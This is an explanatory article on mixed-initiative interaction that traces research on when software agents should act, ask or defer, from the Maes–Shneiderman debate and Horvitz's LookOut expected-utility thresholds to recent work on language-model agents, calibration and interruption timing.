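# Mixed-initiative interaction: when AI agents should act, ask or defer

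## What mixed-initiative interaction is and where the idea came from

In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the computer system may take the next step, and control passes between them. The term comes from research on dialogue between people and computers, and it also fits how people now work with AI agents. An agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a mail client.

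Suppose a person tells an agent to tidy a downloads folder. The agent finds three copies of the same installer, a few hundred old screenshots and a spreadsheet that nobody has opened for two years. It can move the spreadsheet to the trash, where the person can still recover it, or delete it with a shell command, after which only a backup could restore it. The instruction does not make clear whether the person wants old files removed to free disk space or only sorted into subfolders. The person may also have forgotten that the spreadsheet is the only copy of some accounts.

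The agent can act, ask or defer. Acting means carrying out the action now, asking means putting a question to the person first, and deferring means leaving the action undone for now, either to wait for a better moment or to hand the decision to the person. In the downloads folder, the agent might act on the duplicate installers, ask whether it may delete the screenshots, and defer on the spreadsheet by leaving it in place and mentioning it at the end. An agent that asks about every file hands the job back to the person, one that never asks may destroy something valuable, and one that defers too readily leaves the folder untidy.

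### What "initiative" means

Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the term "mixed-initiative" to 1970, when Carbonell used it in connection with a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. They found no consensus among the definitions that followed, partly because "initiative" has several meanings. They cite three that Cohen and colleagues distinguished: control over the flow of a conversation, the power to perform a task that helps solve a problem, and taking over a conversation by presenting a new goal.

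The three don't always occur together. When the agent asks "Shall I delete this spreadsheet?", it steers the conversation for a moment, but the person still decides what happens to the file. If the agent deletes the spreadsheet unprompted, it makes that decision without any conversation. If it offers to clean up the desktop as well, it introduces a goal that the person never mentioned.

Jiang and Arkin, who work on robots, use a stricter test. They split a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, and they call the initiative in a phase mixed only if each party may take control of that phase from the other. There is no mixed initiative if a person sets the goal and then only watches while the agent plans and executes. If the person can also move files by hand halfway through, and the agent can then continue from there, the execution is mixed. Most uses of the term are looser and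 include systems whose only initiative is choosing when to ask a question.

### Interface agents and direct manipulation

In the 1990s researchers in human-computer interaction disagreed about whether software should take any initiative. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory built what she called interface agents or software agents, programs that learned a user's preferences and worked on the user's behalf. In a 1994 article, which Elon University reproduces in part, she complained that the dominant style of interface required the user to start every task explicitly and monitor every event. She thought this would have to change if untrained people were to make good use of computers and networks.

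She was referring to direct manipulation, an interface style that Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland named in 1982. The user selects objects by pointing, works in rapid, small, reversible actions, and sees the effect at once, as when dragging a file to the trash. Maes and Shneiderman debated the matter at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts.

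Maes argued that people needed agents to cope with overload. The World Wide Web changed constantly and had no overall structure, its new users had little training, and people with too much to do always end up delegating. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell a Kasbah agent to sell a music CD within two months, asking $12 at first and accepting no less than $9, and the agent would then negotiate with other people's agents. Maes accepted that delegation means giving up some control over details. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still leave the repair to someone else.

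Shneiderman's central issue was responsibility. He argued that people take responsibility for what they do with a system when they understand the display, can predict the result and feel in control. ACM (1997), the computing society behind the second conference, described his side's case similarly when it announced the debate, saying that agents work autonomously, whereas most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Shneiderman also warned that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms turn off automation when they cannot tell what it will do, and so may lose its help in an emergency.

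At the second debate, a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was itself a sort of agent. Most of the pictures came out blurred because Wexelblat did not know that the camera focused on whatever lay in a narrow central area. Shneiderman divided the blame between himself, for giving no instructions, Wexelblat, as the user, and perhaps the manufacturer, for a design without proper feedback. When an agent deletes the wrong file, blame could likewise fall on the person who delegated the task, the person at the controls or the maker.

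Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and said that users must be able to bypass an agent when they want to. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table", so long as what the user sees remains predictable. For example, a computer constantly rearranges data on its disk, but users still find their files where they saved them. Maes thought they disagreed mostly because they had chosen different kinds of problems. He worked with professionals and well-organised data, while she worked with untrained users and the Web.

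When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes answered that she had deliberately picked applications in which errors, such as suggesting a dull Web page, do little harm, because she believed it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Her case for delegation therefore left open how an agent should behave when its mistakes could do serious harm.

### Allen's account and Horvitz's proposal

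James Allen of the University of Rochester came to the subject from dialogue and planning. *TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) describes a planning assistant for settings such as logistics, where a person and a computer have to work closely together on problems that neither could manage alone. Allen, as quoted by Jiang and Arkin, defines mixed-initiative interaction as a flexible strategy in which each party contributes what it does best. In the most general case, the parties negotiate their roles as they work instead of fixing them beforehand. At a more basic level, the system only volunteers information out of turn.

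Allen also argued that each party should decide whether to take the initiative by monitoring the task and weighing its own capability, the other demands on it, and the capabilities of the other parties. For example, if a dispatcher tells a planning system to send a truck by the usual road, and the system has a report that the road is closed, it should say so before agreeing and then let the dispatcher choose another route. In the downloads folder example, the agent would find the duplicates, since it can compare thousands of files quickly, and the person would decide what to do with the spreadsheet, since they know what is in it and why. Ferguson and Allen (2005), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, extended the idea to goals, which in their model can come from the user or the system.

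Knowing who is better placed to take a step is little help if the system is unsure what the person wants. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research built his proposal around that uncertainty. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), he began with the dispute between the two camps and listed the problems with interface agents. They guessed poorly at users' goals, gave too little weight to the costs and benefits of acting, acted at bad times, and gave users too few chances to guide them or repair their results.

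His test system, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft's mail and calendar program, Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in a draft appointment, whichever had the highest expected utility. LookOut combined this automation with direct manipulation. Users could edit the draft before saving it, and if LookOut missed a request for a meeting, they could click an icon to start LookOut themselves. If it could not work out a particular day and time from the message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user.

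Horvitz's "do nothing" overlaps with deferring but is not quite the same. LookOut did nothing when it inferred that the user probably did not want the service. An agent may defer even when the person very likely wants the action, because the moment is wrong or the choice belongs to the person. Horvitz addressed timing separately, advising designers to consider postponing an action until it would distract the user less.

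Later in 1999, *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a collection of short essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, gave the area a common name and definition. In her introduction, Marti Hearst described a strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it is best suited to at the most appropriate time. In his essay, *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, Horvitz urged designers to combine direct control with automation rather than choose between them.

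### Two decisions

Every system of this kind involves two decisions, which are easy to confuse. The first is whether the agent acts, asks or defers at a given step, and the second is who sets and changes the rule it uses to decide. In the downloads folder, whether to delete the spreadsheet is a decision about one step. The person may also have set a rule for every later step by saying at the outset, "Put anything you like in the trash, but check with me before you delete for good."

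Older systems already combined an agent's own decisions with limits set by the user. LookOut chose how to respond to each message, but the user decided whether it ran in a manual or an automated mode, and could set the probabilities at which it would ask or act. A Kasbah agent haggled by itself within a price floor and a deadline set by the seller.

Research on automation distinguishes adaptable automation, in which the user changes how much the system does by itself, from adaptive automation, in which the system makes that change. (Maes called her agents adaptive in another sense, meaning that they followed a user's changing interests.) An adaptive agent could stop asking about deletions after the person had approved twenty in a row, whereas an adaptable one would keep asking until the person changed a setting.

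A system is adaptive if its own software sets its level of independence and adaptable if a person does, however independent it is at a given moment. For example, an agent that asks before every step can be adaptive if its software chose that level of caution. An agent could therefore judge each step well and still be wrong to decide for itself how often to consult the person.

Much of the early work on adaptive automation concerned aircraft. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) describes a US Navy programme on automation that could turn itself on or off, with or without the pilot's explicit consent, in response to a mission event or a live measurement of how the pilot was coping. The aim was to keep the pilot's workload, the mental effort a task demands, at a suitable level. Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire.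 They also study situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening in the system and what will happen next. Reducing workload can also reduce situation awareness, since a pilot who hands a task to the autopilot may follow the aircraft less closely. Later experiments compared the effects on both when the system controls the level of automation and when the user does.

"Level of automation" usually refers to a ten-point scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed in 1978 in a study of remotely operated underwater robots. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the short version that most researchers use. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human.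 At level 10 it acts and ignores the human. Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form a true order, because a system that picks which options a person sees may have more power than one that makes the final choice.

### What language-model agents changed

LookOut only helped with scheduling, so its designers had to estimate one probability, that the user wanted to schedule something. They initially trained the version that Horvitz described in 1999 on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. When the estimate was wrong, the user closed a window or dismissed a question. An agent with a shell and a mail account works on longer tasks, uses more tools, and can have wider effects.

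Johnson and colleagues point out that Sheridan and Verplank drew up their scale for a "single elemental decisive step". Others later extended it to whole activities. Tidying a folder may take an agent dozens of steps, each of which builds on the ones before. If it wrongly concludes early on that two reports are the same document, it may delete one, rename the other and update the links that pointed to both. Each later step looks reasonable given the first mistake. Asking the person to approve every step would wear them out, but if they approve the whole task at the start, they are approving steps that neither they nor the agent can foresee.

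The tools are open-ended as well. Horvitz could list the possible outcomes of opening a calendar and put a value on each, but nobody can do that for a shell, which can list a folder's contents or erase them. Permission to "use the shell" therefore gives the agent very little information about what the person would accept, and a useful rule has to distinguish between commands or their effects.

Finally, the effects can reach people outside the interaction, and some are permanent. Direct manipulation protected users partly by making actions reversible, for example by letting them recover files from the trash, but a sent email has no such protection. If an agent writes to a customer by mistake, the customer has read the message before anyone can withdraw it, and never had the chance to approve or refuse it. Payments and public posts raise the same problem, even though some banks can reverse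 a payment and an author can delete a post. Maes could limit her agents to tasks in which mistakes did little harm. A person who gives a general-purpose agent a mail account and a payment card has not limited it in this way, and a single instruction may require both reversible and irreversible steps.

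## The expected-utility rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's calendar assistant LookOut chose between acting, asking and doing nothing based on the probability that the user wanted to schedule something and a few numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be for the user. Researchers who work on language-model agents still start from this short calculation, though several have found cases where it fails.

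### From a message to a probability

LookOut used a text classifier to estimate p(G|E), the probability that the user had a goal G given the evidence E in a message's header, subject line and body. Here, G was looking at the calendar or making an appointment.

The classifier was a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples which features separate one class of text from another. It was first trained on the 1,000 or so messages already mentioned. Such classifiers usually sort texts by subject, but Horvitz used this one to estimate what the reader would want to do next. A message's subject doesn't always show this. For example, a colleague's note about enjoying Tuesday's lunch mentions a day and a meal but gives the reader no reason to open a calendar. LookOut also collected new examples by storing a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar within a set time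 of reading it. Users could schedule retraining on the stored messages.

LookOut began a second, more laborious phase only if the probability was high enough. It searched the text for a date and time, counting from the day the sender wrote, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's message meant today. It could also interpret phrases such as "later in the week" or "grab lunch". It then filled in a draft appointment with what it had found.

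LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, acted when it was high, and asked when it was in between. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud and listened for "yeah", "not now" or "go away". If the user did not answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer before doing so when the probability was higher.

### The threshold between acting and doing nothing

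Suppose first that LookOut cannot ask. The user either wants the service or does not, and LookOut either acts or does nothing, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from zero to one for how good it is for the user. The utility of acting (A) when the user does not have the goal (G) is written u(A,¬G), where ¬ means "not".

| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
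|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | u(A,G) | u(A,¬G) |
| LookOut does nothing | u(¬A,G) | u(¬A,¬G) |

LookOut does not know which column it is in, so it weights the two outcomes in each row by their probabilities. With p as shorthand for p(G|E):

Expected utility of acting = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Expected utility of doing nothing = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Plotted against p, each of these is a straight line. The line for acting normally rises, because acting is worth more the likelier it is that the user wants it, and the line for doing nothing falls. They cross at a probability that Horvitz calls p*. Below p* doing nothing has the higher expected utility, and above it acting does. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives

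p* = H / (H + B)

where H = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) is what the user loses when LookOut acts on a goal they do not have, and B = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G) is what they lose when it does nothing about a goal they do have. If the two losses are equal, p* is 0.5. If an unwanted action is three times as bad as a missed chance to help, p* is 0.75.

The threshold changes when circumstances change either loss. Horvitz gives three examples. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone deep in another task, so H grows and the threshold rises. On a large screen, the window covers less of what the user is looking at, so H shrinks and the threshold falls. A user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear, so B grows and the threshold falls.

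### Adding the question

Asking, which Horvitz calls dialogue, brings two more outcomes. u(D,G) is the utility of asking a user who does have the goal, and u(D,¬G) that of asking one who does not. The expected utility of asking is again a straight line:

Expected utility of asking = p × u(D,G) + (1 − p) × u(D,¬G)

If the user does not want the service, a question is usually less annoying than an action, so u(D,¬G) is above u(A,¬G). If the user does want it, a question only delays it, so u(D,G) is below u(A,G). The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting, and in the middle of the graph it may lie above the lines for both acting and doing nothing. If it does, there are two thresholds instead of one. The probabilities between them make up the asking range, where asking has the highest expected utility. Doing nothing is best below the lower threshold, and acting is best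 above the upper one, which is now the action threshold.

Each threshold has the same form as p*:

Lower threshold = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)])

Upper threshold = [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)])

Once someone has set the utilities, a program only has to check, for each message, which range p falls in.

### A worked example

Horvitz does not give LookOut's default utilities, so these values are illustrative. Acting is worth 1 if the user has the goal and 0 if they do not. Doing nothing is worth 0.3 if they have the goal and 0.8 if they do not. Asking is worth 0.8 if they have the goal and 0.6 if they do not.

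The expected utility of acting is then p, that of doing nothing is 0.8 − 0.5p, and that of asking is 0.6 + 0.2p. If the assistant cannot ask, acting is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. If it can, doing nothing is best when p is below 0.2/0.7 (about 0.29), asking is best from there to 0.6/0.8 (0.75), and acting is best above that. An assistant that estimates p at 0.6 should therefore act if it cannot ask, but should ask if it can, because asking has an expected utility of 0.72 and acting only 0.6.

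Now suppose the assistant also sends the invitation, and a mistake would reach a dozen clients, so an unwanted action is worth −3 instead of 0. The upper threshold rises to 3.6/3.8, about 0.95, while the lower one stays at 0.29 because it does not depend on how bad an unwanted action is. The assistant now asks in some cases where it would have acted before, but the cases in which it does nothing stay the same.

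More disruptive questions shrink the asking range from both ends. If each question lowers the user's utility by 0.1 more than in the first version, perhaps because they are in a meeting, asking is worth 0.7 and 0.5, and the range becomes 0.43–0.63. If it lowers utility by a little over 0.17 more, asking is never best and the single threshold of 0.53 returns.

| Illustrative case | Nothing or act, if asking is impossible | Nothing to asking | Asking to acting |
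|---|---|---|---|
| Starting utilities | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Unwanted action worth −3 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Each question costs 0.1 more | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| User in a hurry: doing nothing about a real goal worth 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.75 |

A utility of −3 lies outside Horvitz's scale from zero to one, but the thresholds still hold because they depend only on ratios of differences between utilities. Adding the same number to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the thresholds unchanged. For example, adding 3 to every utility in the second case and dividing by 4 puts them all between zero and one. The unwanted invitation then has a utility of 0 and almost all the others fall between 0.8 and 1, because minor annoyances matter little compared with a serious mistake.

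### What a question is worth

The two utilities for asking can be derived from the others. In the example, asking has a utility of 0.8 when the user has the goal, which is 0.2 less than acting, and 0.6 when the user doesn't, which is 0.2 less than doing nothing. Asking therefore amounts to giving up 0.2 to find out which case applies and then doing the right thing. This can be compared with how much utility the user would lose, on average, if the assistant chose now instead of with full information. Decision theorists call this average loss the expected value of perfect information, or expected regret. When the probability of a goal is 0.5, the best immediate choice is to do nothing, with an expected utility of 0.55, whereas an assistant that knew the truth would average 0.9. The difference is 0.35, which is more than the 0.2 lost by asking, so asking is better. The difference exceeds 0.2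 at probabilities between 0.29 and 0.75, the same thresholds as before.

People seem to decide whether to ask in a roughly similar way. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, put 125 people in roles such as a bartender whom a customer asks what drinks there are. The bartender either had a good idea whether the customer wanted alcohol or had none, and the list of drinks was short or long. With a long list, people were more likely to ask about the customer's preference if they did not know it. With a short list, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they more often just named every drink, a safe answer that took little effort and left little to gain from asking.

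In a second experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, participants imagined following instructions such as fetching a pot from a kitchen cabinet, and rated how likely they would be to ask or simply try a door. Going from one cabinet to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, and a third cabinet did not raise it further. Higher stakes, such as taking a sledgehammer to what might be the wrong door, added only about 4 points. Tsvilodub and colleagues read the jump and plateau as a sign of a threshold, which the rule would also lead one to expect. However, participants were judging imagined scenes, and the effect of stakes was small for an action as destructive as demolishing a door.

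A question can reduce an assistant's uncertainty about the user without improving its response. An assistant planning breakfast, for example, may be very unsure how the user spends the weekend, but it has no reason to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that lists several things the user might mean, simulates how the user would answer a question, and estimates how much better its response would then be. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of the exchange. The paper compares this assistant with a version that chose questions by how much they reduced uncertainty about the user's meaning, and with one that kept asking until that uncertainty had fallen far enough. On ambiguous factual questions, when the assistant's answer ended the conversation, the two alternatives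 gave answers of about the same quality, but with one of the models they asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions.

### Design principles that move the thresholds

Horvitz presented the rule among twelve design principles, several of which directly concern the choice between acting and asking. One is to consider uncertainty about the user's goals instead of acting on the most likely guess as if it were certain. Another is to ask the user to resolve important uncertainties, while taking into account the drawback of bothering them needlessly. These two principles are why the rule uses an estimate of p and includes asking as a middle option.

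The others change the utilities. Users should be able to start or stop an automated service easily, and designers should limit the harm done by poor guesses, for example by letting an offer of help time out or letting the user wave it away. If users can start the service by hand, it is less bad when LookOut does nothing, which in the example might raise u(¬A,G) from 0.3 to 0.6. If they can dismiss the window with one click, an unwanted action is less bad, which might raise u(A,¬G) from 0 to 0.4. With both changes, the asking range shrinks from 0.29–0.75 to a single point at 0.5. Asking is then hardly ever worthwhile, because either mistake is easy to correct.

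Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found this effect in their assistant. They ran the ambiguous questions in two versions, one in which the assistant's answer ended the conversation and one in which the user could correct it and receive another answer. In a comparison using a small open model, their assistant asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than any other method they tried. However, another language model simulated the users, so the comparison did not account for people getting tired of correcting the assistant.

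Horvitz also suggests that an assistant do less when it is unsure. LookOut, for example, opened the right week when it could not find the right hour. A modest action like this may be better than either a bold one or a question, and it can be added to the calculation as a fourth option. Suppose the assistant can prepare a draft without saving it, and that this is worth 0.9 if the user wanted an appointment and 0.5 if not. In the example, asking is then best only when the probability that the user wants an appointment is between 0.29 and 0.5. Drafting is best from 0.5 to 0.83, and acting outright is best above 0.83. Drafting replaces asking in the lower part of its range and acting outright in the upper part.

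### One goal and one moment

LookOut had only one goal to consider, but an instruction to an agent can go wrong in several ways, some worse than others. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) extends the rule to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible to carry out or unsafe, and the robot may carry it out, ask about it or refuse it. Derner uses losses instead of utilities. Carrying out an unsafe instruction has a loss of 20, an ambiguous one 5 and an impossible one 3. Asking about a clear instruction has a loss of 1, and refusing it has a loss of 4.

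With the remaining losses filled in, carrying out the instruction is best only if P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(impossible) + 18 × P(unsafe). Suppose an instruction is clear with probability 0.9. If the other 0.1 is the probability that it is ambiguous, the robot should go ahead, because 0.9 is more than 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the other 0.1 is the probability that it is unsafe, the robot should ask, because 0.9 is less than 18 × 0.1 = 1.8. A single threshold on the probability that the instruction is clear therefore can't determine when the robot should act.

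*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, makes the same objection in general terms. It treats the 1999 analysis as a special case that holds for a single step. A fixed threshold on the probability that the user needs help is not guaranteed to be the best policy if the quality or risk of the agent's action varies between occasions. Both vary a great deal for an agent with a shell. The survey also excludes actions that the user has not authorised from the comparison, so no expected benefit can outweigh missing permission.

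An agent that stays silent now can see what happens next and act later. Tang and colleagues' other extension includes this option in the value of silence, whereas the four-outcome table gives doing nothing a fixed value. In the worked example, asking is worth 0.7 at a probability of 0.5. Suppose the next message in the thread has an even chance of settling whether the user wants the meeting, and waiting for it lowers the value by 0.05. The expected value is 0.9 if the message settles the question and 0.7 if it doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.75 after the deduction, more than asking now. LookOut handled time separately, by delaying its offers according to how long users tended to spend on a message of that length. In tasks with many steps, the value of an action also depends on every step that builds on it, which a table of immediate outcomes leaves out. The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues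 built shares this limit in part, because it looks only one exchange ahead, and they call their estimate myopic.

### Who supplies the utilities

The derivation takes the utilities as given, but in practice someone has to choose them. LookOut came with defaults, and users could either enter their own utilities, from which it computed new thresholds, or set the thresholds directly. Users who wanted to watch first could leave it in manual mode and have it show a red check mark whenever it would have acted.

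Setting a threshold directly still involves a judgement about values because, as Horvitz points out, any threshold implies some set of utilities. Under the formula for the upper threshold, a user who chooses 0.9 is treating an unwanted action as worse than a needless question by nine times the disutility of asking. At 0.99, the multiple is ninety-nine. Few people would think of the setting in this way, and someone who chose 0.9 with calendar windows in mind would probably not want the same threshold for deleting files.

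Some outcomes are also hard to measure on one scale. Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted their model of expected regret to the experiment on spoken answers, where listing eight drinks clearly takes more effort than listing four. They did not extend it to the experiment with the cabinets and the sledgehammer because they saw no obvious way to compare the time wasted by an overlong answer with a broken door that may be irreparable.

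An agent's designer can still test how much the choice of losses matters. Derner varied the loss for carrying out an unsafe instruction from 5 to 100 and let the same robot system decide again. In two settings it had not been fitted to, a factory cell and a delivery robot, its average loss per instruction stayed between 0.050 and 0.091. This suggests that small disagreements over the numbers may not matter much. But Derner chose the numbers himself, and he says that testing their influence does not replace asking the people who run a real factory cell.

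Derner also tested giving a language model the table of losses and letting it do the weighing. On household instructions, the explicit rule had an average loss of 0.28, against 0.57 for the model given the table and 0.83 for one simply asked whether to carry out, question or refuse the instruction. In the two new settings, the explicit rule still did better on average. However, its difference from the model with the table was statistically significant for only two of the six model configurations, and it needed eleven model calls per decision instead of one. All the models were small.

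### Calibrated probabilities

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. Among the cases where the agent estimates a 0.8 probability that the user wants the action, the user should want it in about 80%. If they want it in only 60%, an assistant with the starting utilities still acts every time, because 0.8 is above its threshold of 0.75. Its average utility is 0.6, when asking would have given 0.72. Higher stakes require more precise estimates. With an action threshold of 0.95, the agent must tell 0.93 from 0.97, and checking whether it can takes many past cases.

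A classifier's probabilities can be wrong in use if relevant messages were more common in its training set than in real mail. LookOut's first training set had as many relevant messages as irrelevant ones. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on such a set, but only one in ten messages in a real mailbox calls for a calendar, a message scored at 0.8 has a true probability of about 0.31. In the worked example, acting is best at 0.8, but at 0.31 asking is only just better than doing nothing. Learning from the user's own mail may have corrected for this in LookOut, but Horvitz gives no figures on how well its probabilities matched what users wanted.

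Derner shows that the rule can fail abruptly with a language model. One common way to get a probability from such a model is to ask it the same question ten times and count the answers. The models in his tests gave the same answer all ten times for between 74% and 98% of instructions, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. Ten matching answers don't make the answer certain, so the method adds a small constant to the count for each possible answer. Derner chose the constant to fit a set of household instructions. Without a reasoning step, it was 0.447 for Gemma 4 and 0.398 for GPT-6 Luna.

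A unanimous vote for "clear" becomes a probability of about 0.89 with Gemma's constant and 0.90 with Luna's. With Derner's losses, the dividing line between asking and acting falls between the two constants, at 5/12, or 0.417. Gemma's system therefore asked about every instruction that the model had unanimously called clear, while Luna's carried them out. In the two new robot settings, all 42 of Gemma's unanimous "clear" verdicts were correct, so none of those questions was needed. The system's average loss was 0.271, worse than the 0.094 from just asking the model what to do. With the next lower constant on the grid Derner searched, the loss would have been 0.039.

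The rule's arithmetic was correct, but the estimate it used took so few values that one small adjustment moved a whole group of instructions across the threshold at once. To fix this, Derner had the model also rate each instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, impossibility and risk, and combined those ratings with the votes in a statistical model fitted to labelled examples. This removed the jump, and Gemma's loss in the new settings fell to 0.028.

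### Reliable answers

In the worked example, asking lowers utility by 0.2 and always reveals whether the user has the goal. Asking is worth less if the answer is sometimes wrong. If one answer in ten is wrong, whether or not the user has the goal, and the assistant always follows the answer, asking is worth 0.73 to a user with the goal and 0.52 to one without. The range of probabilities in which the assistant should ask then shrinks from 0.29–0.75 to 0.39–0.66. The assistant should now do nothing between 0.29 and 0.39, and act between 0.66 and 0.75.

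The effect is larger when an unwanted action is worth −3, because a mistaken "yes" now allows the action the question was meant to prevent. The asking range becomes 0.57–0.92, so between 0.29 and 0.57 the assistant should do nothing instead of asking. In the extreme case, a person who approves everything without reading it gives the agent no information, so asking only delays the action.

Derner's losses allow for a little of this. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a loss of 2 instead of 1, because a person may insist. The extra 1 is the expected loss if the robot gives in one time in twenty, with a loss of 20 each time. To test whether the system would give in, he had a scripted person reply "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." to any question about an instruction that was not ambiguous. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions, before or after such a reply. This is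 little evidence that it resists pressure, since it refused nearly all of them at once and asked a question in only three of its 852 decisions on them. Real people may also answer only in part, reply ambiguously, or click "yes" without looking.

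## When to interrupt: timing and checkpoints in long tasks

An assistant can be right about what the user wants and still offer it too early. Someone who opens a long message about a project meeting has little use for a calendar window until they have read the message. LookOut therefore had a model of when the user would be ready for its help, in addition to the one-step rule for acting, asking or doing nothing.

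Horvitz recorded how long several users looked at a message before they started the scheduling service by hand. Users took longer with longer messages, and the time followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. The sample he plotted came from one user, whose messages were at most 2,500 bytes (roughly 400 words) and who never took more than ten seconds. LookOut delayed its offers to match a default curve from these studies. It could also learn an individual user's timing or wait for a fixed time that the user chose.

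The recorded times come only from messages that led to scheduling, so they show when a willing user is ready but not how much an offer bothers someone who doesn't want it. Message length is also a crude guide, and Horvitz was still studying whether vague or complicated dates made people take longer. He noted that the utilities in the one-step rule could vary with time. For example, an unwanted window might count as worse two seconds after the message opened than ten seconds after.

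### What an interruption costs

A user may also be busy with something unrelated to the message. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), priced interruptions by asking users how much they would pay to avoid them. The price depends on the kind of interruption and on what the user is doing, which a computer can only infer from evidence such as typing, calendar entries and nearby conversation. The expected cost is the average of the prices in each state, weighted by the probability of that state, as in the one-step rule. If a user would pay $1 to avoid an alert when busy and nothing when free, and the probability that they are busy is 0.7, the expected cost is 70 cents. The alert should appear now only if seeing it now instead of later is worth more than 70 cents.

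To train the first of these models, two people watched five hours of video of themselves at work and labelled each stretch as a good or bad time to interrupt. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) replaced the video with a pop-up that asked at intervals whether the user was busy. After several weeks, models trained on some of four colleagues' answers predicted the rest with an accuracy of between 0.70 and 0.87. Always guessing a person's more common answer would be right at least half the time, so the lower figures show only modest skill. Collecting the answers also meant interrupting the participants, who found the pop-ups somewhat annoying.

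### Waiting for a better moment

A system can hold back an alert if it expects the user to be free soon, but some messages lose their value if they wait too long. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied a compromise called bounded deferral, in which the system holds an alert until the user becomes free or a set maximum time has passed.

Researchers analysed logs from 113 Microsoft employees who had written their own rules for when they counted as busy, based on their computer activity and on whether a microphone picked up conversation. Over three working days the logs contained 4,803 busy spells, which lasted 43 seconds on average. Most ended within a minute or two. For two employees, the researchers also compared a week of incoming email with the logs. Immediate alerts for every message would have interrupted one of them 20 times while busy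 and the other 80 times. Holding alerts until the employee was free, for up to four minutes, would have cut this to 4 and 0. However, nobody received the delayed alerts. The rules may also have made the spells look short, since switching programs could end one without ending the person's train of thought.

Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how long the maximum wait should be. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy user, f(t) the loss from seeing the message t seconds late, and g(t) the probability that the user is still busy after t seconds. The expected cost of a maximum wait of t is

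W(t) = [c + f(t)] × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × [−g′(s)] ds

The first term covers the case where the user is still busy at the limit and suffers both the interruption and the full delay. The integral covers the cases where the user becomes free at an earlier time s and suffers only the delay up to s.

The formula becomes simple if a busy user is equally likely to become free in every second, at a rate λ. Waiting longer lowers the expected cost as long as each second of delay costs less than λc, where c is the cost of an interruption. With an average busy spell of 43 seconds and an interruption that costs $1, λc is about 2.3 cents a second, or $1.40 a minute. Delaying a newsletter never costs that much, so it should wait until the user is free. A message that loses value faster than that from the start should appear at once. Under this assumption, a maximum wait makes sense only if the cost of delay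 starts below λc and later rises above it, as it does for a reminder about a meeting that starts in ten minutes.

The same calculation applies to an agent's questions. If the agent cannot continue without the answer, any delay in asking leaves it idle. If it can work on another part of the task in the meantime, the question can wait.

Holding back all notifications has drawbacks too. When Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked people to turn off email notifications for a week, some checked their mail more often than before and others less. Only about a quarter of notifications had made people switch to their mail immediately, yet users valued knowing what had arrived.

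### Timing unprompted help

More recent studies have looked at when assistants built on language models should volunteer help. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) reports 398 cases in which a programming assistant stepped in unprompted, each time after a particular event in the programmer's work. Programmers took up the help in 212 cases (53.3%), ignored it in 138 (34.7%) and found it disruptive in 48 (12.1%).

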